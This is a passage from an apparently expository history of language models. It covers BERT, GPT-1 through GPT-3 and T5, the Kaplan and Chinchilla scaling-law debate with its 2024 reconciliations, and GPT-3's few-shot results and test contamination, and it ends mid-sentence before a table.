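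The Transformer was originally a translation system. It scored 28.4 on BLEU for English to German, more than two points above the best earlier result. For English to French, Vaswani and colleagues reported 41.8, compared with 34.8 for the five-model recurrent system of 2014. Training the English-to-French model took three and a half days on eight graphics processors, which they described as a small fraction of the compute used to train the best earlier models.

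### GPT-1

In June 2018, OpenAI combined the Transformer with pre-training and fine-tuning in a model now known as GPT-1 (Generative Pre-trained Transformer). Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described it in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pre-trained it to predict the next token, for 100 epochs, on more than 7,000 unpublished books, which they chose for their long stretches of continuous text. The 1B Word Benchmark that ELMo used is about the same size, but its sentences are shuffled, so a model cannot learn from it how one sentence leads to the next.

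Fine-tuning changed all the parameters, but the only new ones were a single output layer and the vectors for a few marker tokens. To avoid designing a network for each task, Radford and colleagues rewrote every task as a continuous sequence of tokens. To test whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two with a marker between them. For multiple-choice questions, they joined the passage and the question to each possible answer in turn and compared the model's scores. They also kept some next-token training during fine-tuning, which sped up learning and improved results on new examples:

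fine-tuning loss = task loss + 0.5 × next-token loss

Three epochs on the labelled data were enough for most tasks.

GPT-1 improved on the best published results for 9 of 12 datasets, although many of the systems it beat had been specialised for one task. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5 per cent of the time, compared with a previous best of 77.6. On RACE, a set of reading questions from middle and high school exams, it raised the best accuracy from 53.3 to 59.0 per cent. On GLUE, a benchmark that combines several tests of language understanding, it scored 72.8, compared with a previous best of 68.9. It did poorly on RTE, a small dataset of about 2,500 labelled sentence pairs, where it reached 56.0 per cent and an earlier system trained on several tasks together had reached 61.7.

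### BERT and the masked-token objective

GPT-1 can use only the text to the left of each token. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued in *BERT* that this is a handicap in tasks such as finding an answer in a passage, where the words on both sides matter. But if a network with several layers used both sides to predict every word, information about each word would reach its own prediction through its neighbours, making the task trivial.

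The Google researchers' solution was to hide some of the tokens. If M is the set of positions chosen for prediction and ũ is the altered text, the loss is

loss = −(1/|M|) × Σ ln P(uᵢ | ũ), summed over the positions i in M

In the example sentence, the input might become "The ship ___ the harbour", with "left" as the target. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.30, the loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. The word "harbour" makes "left" and "entered" more likely than "sank", but a left-to-right model could not use that word to predict the missing one.

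BERT is trained to predict a randomly chosen 15 per cent of the tokens in its training text, or 150 out of every 1,000. On average, a mask marker replaces 120 of these 150, a random token replaces 15, and the other 15 stay as they are. Not all are masked because the mask marker never occurs in fine-tuning, and a network trained only on masked positions would be poorly prepared for ordinary text. A drawback of this objective is that 1,000 tokens provide only 150 predictions, compared with about 1,000 under the next-token objective.

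In pre-training, BERT also had to predict whether one passage followed another in the original document, which was true for half of the pairs. This target also came from the text itself. The pre-training data was a collection of books with 800 million words and the English Wikipedia with 2.5 billion.

For each task, Devlin and colleagues added one output layer and fine-tuned all the parameters. BERT-Base has 110 million parameters, the same size as GPT-1, and BERT-Large has 340 million. The table shows their results on three GLUE tasks and the average over eight.

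| Task (labelled examples) | Best before GPT-1 | GPT-1 | BERT-Base | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another (392,000) | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical (8,500) | 35.0 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| RTE, whether one sentence follows from another (2,500) | 61.7 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Average | 74.0 | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 |

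On the official GLUE ranking, which includes one more dataset, BERT-Large scored 80.5 and GPT-1 72.8. BERT-Base and GPT-1 have nearly the same architecture apart from the direction of attention, but BERT also trained on about four times as much text and had the extra sentence task, so the gap between them can't be attributed to two-sided context alone. Comparing BERT-Base with BERT-Large better isolates the effect of model size. The larger model did better on every task, especially those with few labelled examples.

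Fine-tuning took little compute. Anyone starting from the pre-trained model could reproduce every result in the paper in at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors, and Google released the model and the code. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), pre-training on large text collections and then fine-tuning became the dominant practice in language processing at about this time, and Transformers gained the most from it.

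### GPT-2 without fine-tuning

BERT still needed labelled examples for each task. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested whether a language model could perform tasks without them. Their model, GPT-2, has 1.5 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as GPT-1. They trained it on WebText, a new dataset of millions of web pages.

Ordinary web pages contain questions with answers, articles with summaries and sentences with translations, so a model that learns to predict the next token on them gets some practice at these tasks. OpenAI tested this on CoQA, a dataset of questions about passages, by giving GPT-2 a document and questions and using the text it generated as the answers. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, equalling or beating three of the four baseline systems without using any of CoQA's more than 127,000 training examples. Pre-training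 alone had taught the model to do the task at a usable level, but the fourth baseline still scored higher, so it could not yet replace fine-tuning. OpenAI later took the same approach with GPT-3, a much larger model.

### T5 and a comparison of objectives

By 2019, published models differed in architecture, data and objective at once, which made it hard to tell which choices mattered. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel et al., 2019) compared methods systematically. Google used the results to build T5, a model with up to 11 billion parameters, and trained it on C4, a cleaned collection of web text.

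The objective that did best in their comparison was span corruption, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), an overview of the field. Span corruption replaces groups of neighbouring words with placeholders and trains the model to write out the missing words. The example sentence could become "The ship X harbour", with "X left the" as the target. Like BERT's objective, this lets the model use the text on both sides of a gap, but the model learns to generate text instead of filling in single tokens.

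T5 also treats every task as turning one text into another. BERT can output only a category or a part of its input, so each kind of task needs a suitable output layer. T5 writes a category as a word and a numerical score as a string of digits. Translation, summarisation, question answering and classification can therefore all use the same network and loss.

### How much text the models used

Epoch AI gives the following figures for dataset size and training compute. The word2vec entry is a larger version that Google published in October 2013.

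| Model | Dataset size (words or tokens) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, large version (2013) | 33 billion | 3.9 × 10^16 |
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1 billion | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| BERT-Large (2018) | 3.3 billion | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 11 billion | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| T5-11B (2019) | 200 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 |

Several of these numbers are uncertain. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) puts GPT-2's training data at 4 billion tokens, or about 3 billion words, even though it also draws on Epoch AI's data. By that figure, the dataset grew fourfold from GPT-1 to GPT-2, rather than elevenfold. For T5, Epoch AI lists 200 billion tokens for the 11-billion-parameter model but 26 billion for a smaller version released on the same day. The table's compute figure for GPT-1 may be too low. The model trained for 100 epochs on about 800 million words, or roughly 107 billion tokens in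 total, for which the 6ND rule gives 7 × 10^19 FLOP, about four times as much.

These errors are small compared with the difference between word2vec and the later models. Word2vec was trained on three times as much text as GPT-2, more than five years earlier, but GPT-2 used nearly 50,000 times as much compute. Unlabelled text was already plentiful in 2013. Over the next six years, researchers found ways to use far more computation on each word and to apply what the network learned to other tasks.

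## 2017 to 2022: scaling laws and the split between model size and data

A developer with more compute can train a larger network, use more text, or do both. From 2017, researchers fitted scaling laws to guide this choice. These formulas relate a model's loss to its number of parameters N, its training data D and its training compute C, and let a developer estimate the result of a large run from a series of small ones. The two best-known sets, from 2020 and 2022, implied very different ways to divide compute between model size and data.

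### Error and dataset size in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls as a training set grows. They trained leading networks from four fields on subsets of each field's data, each subset about twice the size of the one before. For each subset they searched for the model size with the lowest error. The experiments took about 50 years of graphics-processor time.

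In all four fields the error followed a power law:

error ≈ a × D^−b

Each tenfold increase in data therefore cuts the error by a fixed percentage, as in the formula for Deep Speech 2. Most earlier theory had put b at 0.5 or 1. At 0.5, ten times the data would remove 68 per cent of the error. Most of the measured exponents were much smaller:

| Task and error measure | Exponent b | Cut in error from ten times the data (per cent) |
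|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word (loss) | 0.066 | 14 |
| Predicting the next character (loss) | 0.094 | 19 |
| Translation (share of wrong tokens) | 0.128 | 26 |
| Speech recognition (share of wrong characters) | 0.299 | 50 |
| Image classification (top-1 error) | 0.309 | 51 |

Changing a network's design moved its curve up or down but hardly affected the slope. Two recurrent networks with different structures had nearly identical exponents for next-word prediction. Hestness and colleagues suggested that researchers could therefore compare designs on small datasets and expect similar relative gains on large ones.

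The power law holds only over a middle range. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image classifiers did little better than guessing. With enough data, error should level off above zero, because some labels are wrong and some outcomes are unpredictable. If the network's size is fixed, its error levels off sooner. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Because this limit depends on model size, a formula based on data alone cannot describe it.

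Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put model size and data into one formula. Leaving out an extra factor for models so small that they merely guess, it has the form

error ≈ E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model and the dataset become. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too little data. The researchers tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets. They fitted it to runs with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the examples, then used it to predict the error of larger runs. On ImageNet and on a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predictions were off by less than 5 per cent on average.

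### Three power laws for language models

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended this work to Transformers. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They left the embedding parameters (the word and position vectors) out of their parameter count, N, because the trends looked cleaner without them.

They found a separate power law for each of the three quantities, valid when the other two do not hold the model back:

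| Limiting quantity | Loss | Cut in loss from a tenfold increase (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16 |
| Tokens D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20 |
| Compute C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 11 |

The compute law assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each budget. It gives a loss of 2.66 for 1 petaflop/s-day. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, so the loss falls to 2.37 at 10 petaflop/s-days and 2.11 at 100. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from 7.0 to 9.4 and then to 12.1 per cent. By this law, returns diminish so steeply that halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

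The proportions of the network had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a 48-layer model shaped like GPT-2. Recurrent networks did as well as Transformers on tokens early in the context, but did worse on later ones.

Kaplan and colleagues combined the laws for parameters and data in a joint formula:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10^13 / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10^13 / D]^0.103

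The constants differ slightly from those in the table because this is a separate fit. For a model with a billion parameters and a dataset of 22 billion tokens, the first term in the brackets is about 3,600 and the second about 820, so the loss is 2.37. Unlimited data would remove the second term and lower the loss only to 2.32, whereas unlimited parameters would lower it to 2.00. The formula also implies that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid overfitting.

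### The advice to favour model size

This overfitting rule does not yet tell a developer how to spend a fixed amount of compute. Since C ≈ 6ND, a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best split changes with the budget as

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. They had found that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so it is more efficient to train a very large model and stop early, when its loss is still about 10 per cent above the level it would eventually reach. The more usual practice was to train a smaller model to within about 2 per cent of its eventual loss. They estimated that the larger model reaches the same loss using 65 per cent less compute. It has 2.7 times as many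 parameters but needs 7.7 times fewer training steps. They suggested that "big models may be more important than big data".

Kaplan and colleagues' formulas implied a limit to this advice. If data grows as slowly as they recommended, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two laws cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, although they thought each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. The power laws had to fail at or before that point. Later the same year, GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of the compute at which the laws cross.

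The advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and of several later models, according to Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. For two years developers built larger networks and kept the amount of text at or below 300 billion tokens:

| Model (developer) | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
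|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

### Three estimates of the best split

Chinchilla, the last model in the table, came from a study that reached the opposite conclusion. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways.

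1. They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and plotted loss against compute. For 1,500 amounts of compute, they noted which size had the lowest loss and how many tokens it had processed.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and spent each one on models of many sizes. On every budget, small models did badly because they had too few parameters, and large ones because they got through too little text. The best size lay at the bottom of the valley between them.
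3. They fitted a formula of the same form as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues had used to the final losses of all the runs.

The table gives the exponents, together with the number of tokens that each method recommends for a small and a very large model.

| Method | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Tokens for 400 million parameters | Tokens for 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best runs at each amount of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8.0 billion | 21 trillion |
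| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 7.7 billion | 27 trillion |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 9.2 billion | 94 trillion |

All three methods imply that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. With exponents of 0.50, ten times the compute calls for 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens, so the ratio stays at about 20 tokens per parameter. By the first method, a model of GPT-3's size needs 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 had. Repeating the second method gave an exponent for N of 0.50 on a different web dataset and 0.53 on computer code. But the last column shows that a small difference in the exponents matters a lot for models far larger than any in the experiments.

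With its constants to four digits, the fitted formula is

L(N, D) = 1.693 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

The best split follows from it in two steps. For a fixed budget, D equals C/(6N), so any increase in N lowers the second term and raises the third. The loss is lowest where these two effects cancel, which happens when

0.3392 × 406.4/N^0.3392 = 0.2849 × 410.7/D^0.2849

As the budget grows, N^0.3392 must therefore stay proportional to D^0.2849. Since C ≈ 6ND, N grows as C raised to the power 0.2849/(0.3392 + 0.2849), or about 0.46. If the two exponents in the formula were equal, this power would be 0.50.

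The formula also shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Its 280 billion parameters give a size term of only 0.05, but its 300 billion tokens give a data term of 0.22, for a total loss of 1.97. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about the same compute. The size term rises to 0.09, but the data term falls to 0.14, which lowers the total loss to 1.92.

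### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly, Gopher 60.0 and GPT-3 43.9. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4. Chinchilla also takes much less compute to run because it has a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

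Chinchilla also had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a standard collection of test texts. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this result less weight because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages.

Besides having a different split between size and data, Chinchilla was trained with a newer version of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, and kept a more precise copy of its weights during training than Gopher did. In a test on models with 680 million parameters, these changes alone lowered the loss, so they may account for some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher.

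A smaller experiment avoids this problem. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, the optimal size is about 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 laws and about 2.9 billion under the first DeepMind method. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions. By C ≈ 6ND, the budget allowed about 35 billion training tokens for the larger model and about 60 billion for the smaller. The smaller model reached a lower final loss.

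Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the best model size grew a little more slowly than a power law at their largest compute budgets. They warned that they might therefore still be recommending models that are too large.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference in results on the learning rate, which developers usually raise during a short warm-up and then lower gradually. Kaplan and colleagues set this decay to last for about 130 billion tokens in every run, and used the loss partway through a run as the loss of a shorter one. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the losses were higher than those of runs designed to be short. This would make training on little data look less effective than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a badly matched decay raises the loss, but they didn't show that it changes the best split between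 model size and data.

Two studies from 2024 tested this explanation, and both found that it accounts for little of the disagreement.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed instead to how the two teams counted parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues included the embedding parameters and Kaplan and colleagues did not. This makes almost no difference in a large model such as GPT-3, where embeddings are about 0.4 per cent of the parameters, but in a tiny model they are nearly all of them. For example, a one-layer network of width 8 has 768 parameters by Kaplan's count and about 410,000 more in its embeddings.

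Leaving embedding parameters out of the count raises the exponent measured on small models. Embedding parameters grow in proportion to the network's width, and the rest grow roughly with its cube if depth and width increase together. Embeddings make up most of a very small model, so its total parameter count is roughly proportional to N^(1/3), where N is the count without embeddings. If training data D should grow in step with the total, as the Chinchilla results imply, then D ∝ N^(1/3). Compute C by Kaplan's count is then 6ND ∝ N^(4/3), which gives N ∝ C^0.75. A developer who measured only very small models would therefore find an exponent close to 0.73 even if the true exponent for large models was 0.50.

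Pearce and Song checked this by simulation. They used the Chinchilla formula to generate loss curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, removed the embedding parameters from the count and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.74 with the original constants. They also trained five models, ranging from 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule had a much smaller effect.

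Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result with new training runs, then corrected one setting at a time. They used models of 5 to 901 million parameters and two web datasets. They started from Kaplan's uncorrected exponent of 0.88, which the 2020 paper had adjusted to 0.73 to allow for its choice of batch size.

| Setting | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
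| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Last layer included in size and compute | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Batch size and optimiser tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The last layer of a language model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models and about 90 per cent for the smallest. The long warm-up also distorted the results for small models. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which was longer than the best training run for some of them, so they needed extra data to get past it. The fixed batch size of about half a million tokens caused a similar problem, because small models on small budgets got only a few hundred training steps.

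Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setting reached about 0.50 without any decay. Decay has little influence on the best split, but it is still worth using because it lowers the loss.

Both 2024 studies found an exponent close to 0.50, but they attribute the gap to different causes. Pearce and Song could explain most of it by parameter counting alone. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, counting the last layer lowered the exponent by 0.13 to 0.17, and warm-up and tuning accounted for most of the rest. Model size may explain part of this difference. Pearce and Song simulated networks with as few as 790 non-embedding parameters, where embeddings make up nearly all the parameters, while Porian and colleagues trained no model with fewer than 5 million.

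### The refitted formula and later work

One inconsistency remained within the Chinchilla paper, since its fitted formula gave an exponent of 0.46 and the other two methods about 0.50. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed the original data and fitted the formula again. Pearce and Song give the new constants:

L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

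With the refitted constants, the exponent for model size, N, becomes 0.51. For Gopher's compute budget, the original constants give a best size of about 40 billion parameters, with 59 training tokens per parameter. The refitted constants give about 72 billion parameters, with 18 tokens per parameter, almost exactly the split Hoffmann and colleagues chose for Chinchilla. The refit therefore removes the main reason to think data should grow faster than model size.

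The refitted formula also changes how loss is predicted to fall with compute. Kaplan's compute law has no floor, so its predicted loss falls towards zero. In the refitted formula, only the part of the loss above 1.817 can shrink, in proportion to C^−0.178, so ten times the compute removes about 34 per cent of that part. This would reduce a loss of 2.66 to 2.38, nearly the same as the 2.37 from Kaplan's law. But for a model with a loss of 2.00, the refitted formula predicts a cut of only 3 per cent, while Kaplan's law still predicts 11 per cent. The two studies used different texts and tokens, so their losses are not strictly comparable, but the example shows why small models, which have higher losses, could not reveal the difference.

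Growing model size and data at the same rate has remained the standard advice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as about 20 tokens per parameter and describes GPT-3 and Gopher as undertrained. It attributes the 2020 result to measurements taken early in unfinished training runs. This explanation fits Porian and colleagues' finding about warm-up but omits how parameters were counted, which both 2024 studies found to matter.

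The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also less certain than the exponent. In the tuned experiments of Porian and colleagues, the best ratio ranged from 14 to 16 on one dataset and from 11 to 22 on the other. The ratio is meant only to minimize loss for a fixed training budget, so a developer who also has to pay to run the model may prefer a smaller one trained on far more tokens per parameter.

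## 2020: GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

OpenAI followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to favour model size, and gave GPT-3 about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. OpenAI wanted to test whether a model this large could do a new task from instructions or a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. Learning a task this way is called in-context learning, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

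### The case against fine-tuning for each task

Fine-tuning had produced most of the best results on language tasks since 2018, but Brown and colleagues had three objections to it. First, it needs a new labelled dataset for every task, which is hard to collect for tasks such as critiquing a short story. Second, it fits a large model to a narrow set of examples, so the model can pick up accidental patterns that give the right answer only within that dataset. Test questions from the same source share these patterns, so a high score may overstate the model's ability. Third, people can do most language tasks without a large labelled dataset, after a short instruction or one or two examples, and can switch between tasks within a conversation.

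GPT-2 could do some tasks without fine-tuning, but not well. It answered only 4 per cent of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and scored more than 35 points below the best fine-tuned system on CoQA. Because loss fell smoothly as models grew, OpenAI's researchers expected in-context learning to improve with size too.

### Eight models with the same amount of data

To test this, OpenAI trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest. All eight have GPT-2's basic design, except that some attention layers compare each token only with nearby ones.

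Because the models all trained on the same amount of data, differences between them mostly reflect their size. But training compute also rose about 1,400-fold from the smallest to the largest, and the larger models used bigger batches and lower learning rates. The smallest model had 2,400 training tokens per parameter and the 13-billion-parameter model had 23, close to the later Chinchilla rule of 20. Only the largest, with 1.7, fell far below that ratio, so GPT-3's results probably understate what a model of its size can do.

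### The training corpus

The text came from five sources:

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of training (per cent) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 22 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia (English) | 3 | 3 | 3.4 |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and WebText2 is an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset. OpenAI sampled the sources it considered better more often, so WebText2 makes up 4 per cent of the corpus but 22 per cent of the training text. Repeating text risks some overfitting, which the researchers accepted in return for higher quality. Their table lists 2.9 passes through WebText2, but 22 per cent of 300 billion tokens would be about 3.5 passes.

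Common Crawl needed heavy filtering. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from 2016 to 2019 and kept 570 gigabytes. A simple classifier learned to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered web pages, then gave every page a score between 0 and 1. The filter kept a page if a random number exceeded 1 minus its score. With the random distribution OpenAI chose, the chance of keeping a page was

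(2 − score)^−9

OpenAI always kept pages with a score of 1. The chance of keeping a page was about 42 per cent for a score of 0.9, 2.6 per cent for 0.5 and 0.2 per cent for 0. This random selection kept some pages that did not resemble the reference texts. OpenAI also removed near-duplicate documents within each source, and removed WebText's pages from Common Crawl. This shrank the datasets by 10 per cent on average.

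The five sources add up to 499 billion tokens, but training stopped after 300 billion. Epoch AI lists 3.7 × 10^11 data points, which matches the whole corpus converted to words (499 billion tokens × 0.75 words per token is about 374 billion). The 300 billion tokens used in training correspond to about 225 billion words. Comparisons based on Epoch AI's figure therefore count all the text OpenAI had collected, even though more than half of the filtered Common Crawl was never used in training.

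### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts

Brown and colleagues tested the models with different numbers of solved examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt. For adding two-digit numbers, the prompts look like this:

| Setting | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Q: What is 98 plus 45? A: |
| One-shot | Q: What is 48 plus 76? A: 124. Q: What is 98 plus 45? A: |
| Few-shot (two demonstrations here) | Q: What is 48 plus 76? A: 124. Q: What is 20 plus 31? A: 51. Q: What is 98 plus 45? A: |

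In each case, the model continues the text, and the correct continuation is 143. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the general form. The model draws its answer y from

P(y | d₁, d₂, …, d_K, x)

where x is the new input and each d is a demonstration, made up of an input and its answer. K is 0 for zero-shot use and 1 for one-shot use. GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens usually has room for 10 to 100 demonstrations, and the addition test used 50. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers.

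### Results on questions and reading

GPT-3's scores varied widely between benchmarks. In the table, the CoQA and QuAC scores measure overlap with the correct answers, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
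| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| QuAC (questions in a teacher–student dialogue) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE (high school exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

The earlier TriviaQA result came from a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 answered from its parameters alone. T5-11B, which was fine-tuned but also had no documents to search, scored 50.1.

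In LAMBADA, the passage alone doesn't indicate that the next word has to end the sentence, so a language model also gives probability to words that would continue it. Demonstrations with a blank at the end show that the answer is a single final word, though giving only one demonstration lowered the score compared with giving none.

SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, combines eight tasks. Using in-context learning with 32 demonstrations per task, GPT-3 scored 71.8, compared with 69.0 for an older model, BERT-Large, fine-tuned on 125,000 examples. This was still far below the best fine-tuned system, which scored 89.0.

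GPT-3 translated better into English than out of it. With 64 demonstrations, it scored 39.5 BLEU translating Romanian to English but only 21.0 in the other direction. English made up 93 per cent of the words in its training data, and it split text into the same tokens as GPT-2, whose training text was almost entirely English.

### Arithmetic and news articles by model size

The next table shows how three results changed with model size. The first two are few-shot accuracy. The third is how accurately people distinguished generated news articles from real ones, so a lower figure means more convincing text.

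| Parameters | TriviaQA (per cent) | Two-digit addition (per cent) | Human judges (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 2.0 | 76 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 4.1 | 61 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 3.5 | 68 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 4.5 | 62 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 8.9 | 62 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 11.9 | 60 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 55.5 | 55 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 100 | 52 |

TriviaQA accuracy rose steadily with model size. Accuracy on two-digit addition stayed below 12 per cent in models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, then jumped to 55.5 per cent when the model size doubled. GPT-3 was less accurate with longer numbers, getting 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions right, about 25 per cent of four-digit ones and 9 to 10 per cent of five-digit problems. It multiplied two-digit numbers correctly 29.2 per cent of the time.

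Memorised answers are unlikely to explain these results. The researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17 of them, though they checked only two ways of writing a sum and could have missed others. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating.

For the news test, each model wrote articles of about 200 words from the titles and subtitles of 25 real stories, with three earlier news articles also in its prompt. About 80 people in the United States judged each model's articles, mixed with real ones. They could answer "I don't know", and the accuracy figures exclude those answers. The judges' accuracy was 52 per cent for GPT-3, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and 86 per cent for a deliberately bad model. In a second test with articles of about 500 words, their accuracy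 for GPT-3 was again 52 per cent.

This test measured whether the articles looked real, not whether they were true. GPT-3 had no information about the events beyond the headline, so it invented details, and the judges were told not to look anything up.

### Where GPT-3 failed

GPT-3's worst results were often on tasks that compare two pieces of text. In ANLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the questions were chosen to be hard for language models. Guessing gives about 33 per cent. Few-shot GPT-3 scored 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 per cent in the test's three rounds, compared with 73.8, 50.7 and 48.3 for the best fine-tuned systems. The smaller models did no better than chance. In WiC, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The researchers tried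 several wordings of the prompt, but none helped much.

GPT-3 also did badly on some reading tests. On QuAC it scored 13 points below a system that used ELMo. On RACE it scored 46.8 per cent on the high school questions and 58.1 per cent on the middle school questions. GPT-1, which had about 1/1,500 as many parameters, had scored 59.0 per cent on the two sets combined after fine-tuning.

Brown and colleagues suspected that reading only from left to right was part of the problem, since these tasks may require looking back and comparing passages. Devlin and colleagues had made a similar argument for BERT. But OpenAI did not train a model of this size that reads in both directions, so the explanation remained untested.

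### Test questions in the training data

A large crawl of the web is likely to contain some of the questions used to test a model. If the training data included the answers, GPT-3's score could reflect memorization instead of ability. This problem is called contamination.

OpenAI tried to keep test material out of the training data by searching for any sequence of 13 words that also appeared in a test. The filter cut out each match, along with 200 characters on either side. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. The researchers discovered this only after training, and retraining would have cost too much.

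They estimated the effect instead. For each benchmark, they set aside every question that shared a sequence of words with the training data, usually 8 to 13 words long, and scored GPT-3 on the rest. A clearly lower score on these "clean" questions would suggest that memorisation had inflated the result. For a quarter of the benchmarks, the search flagged more than half of the questions, but most scores hardly changed:

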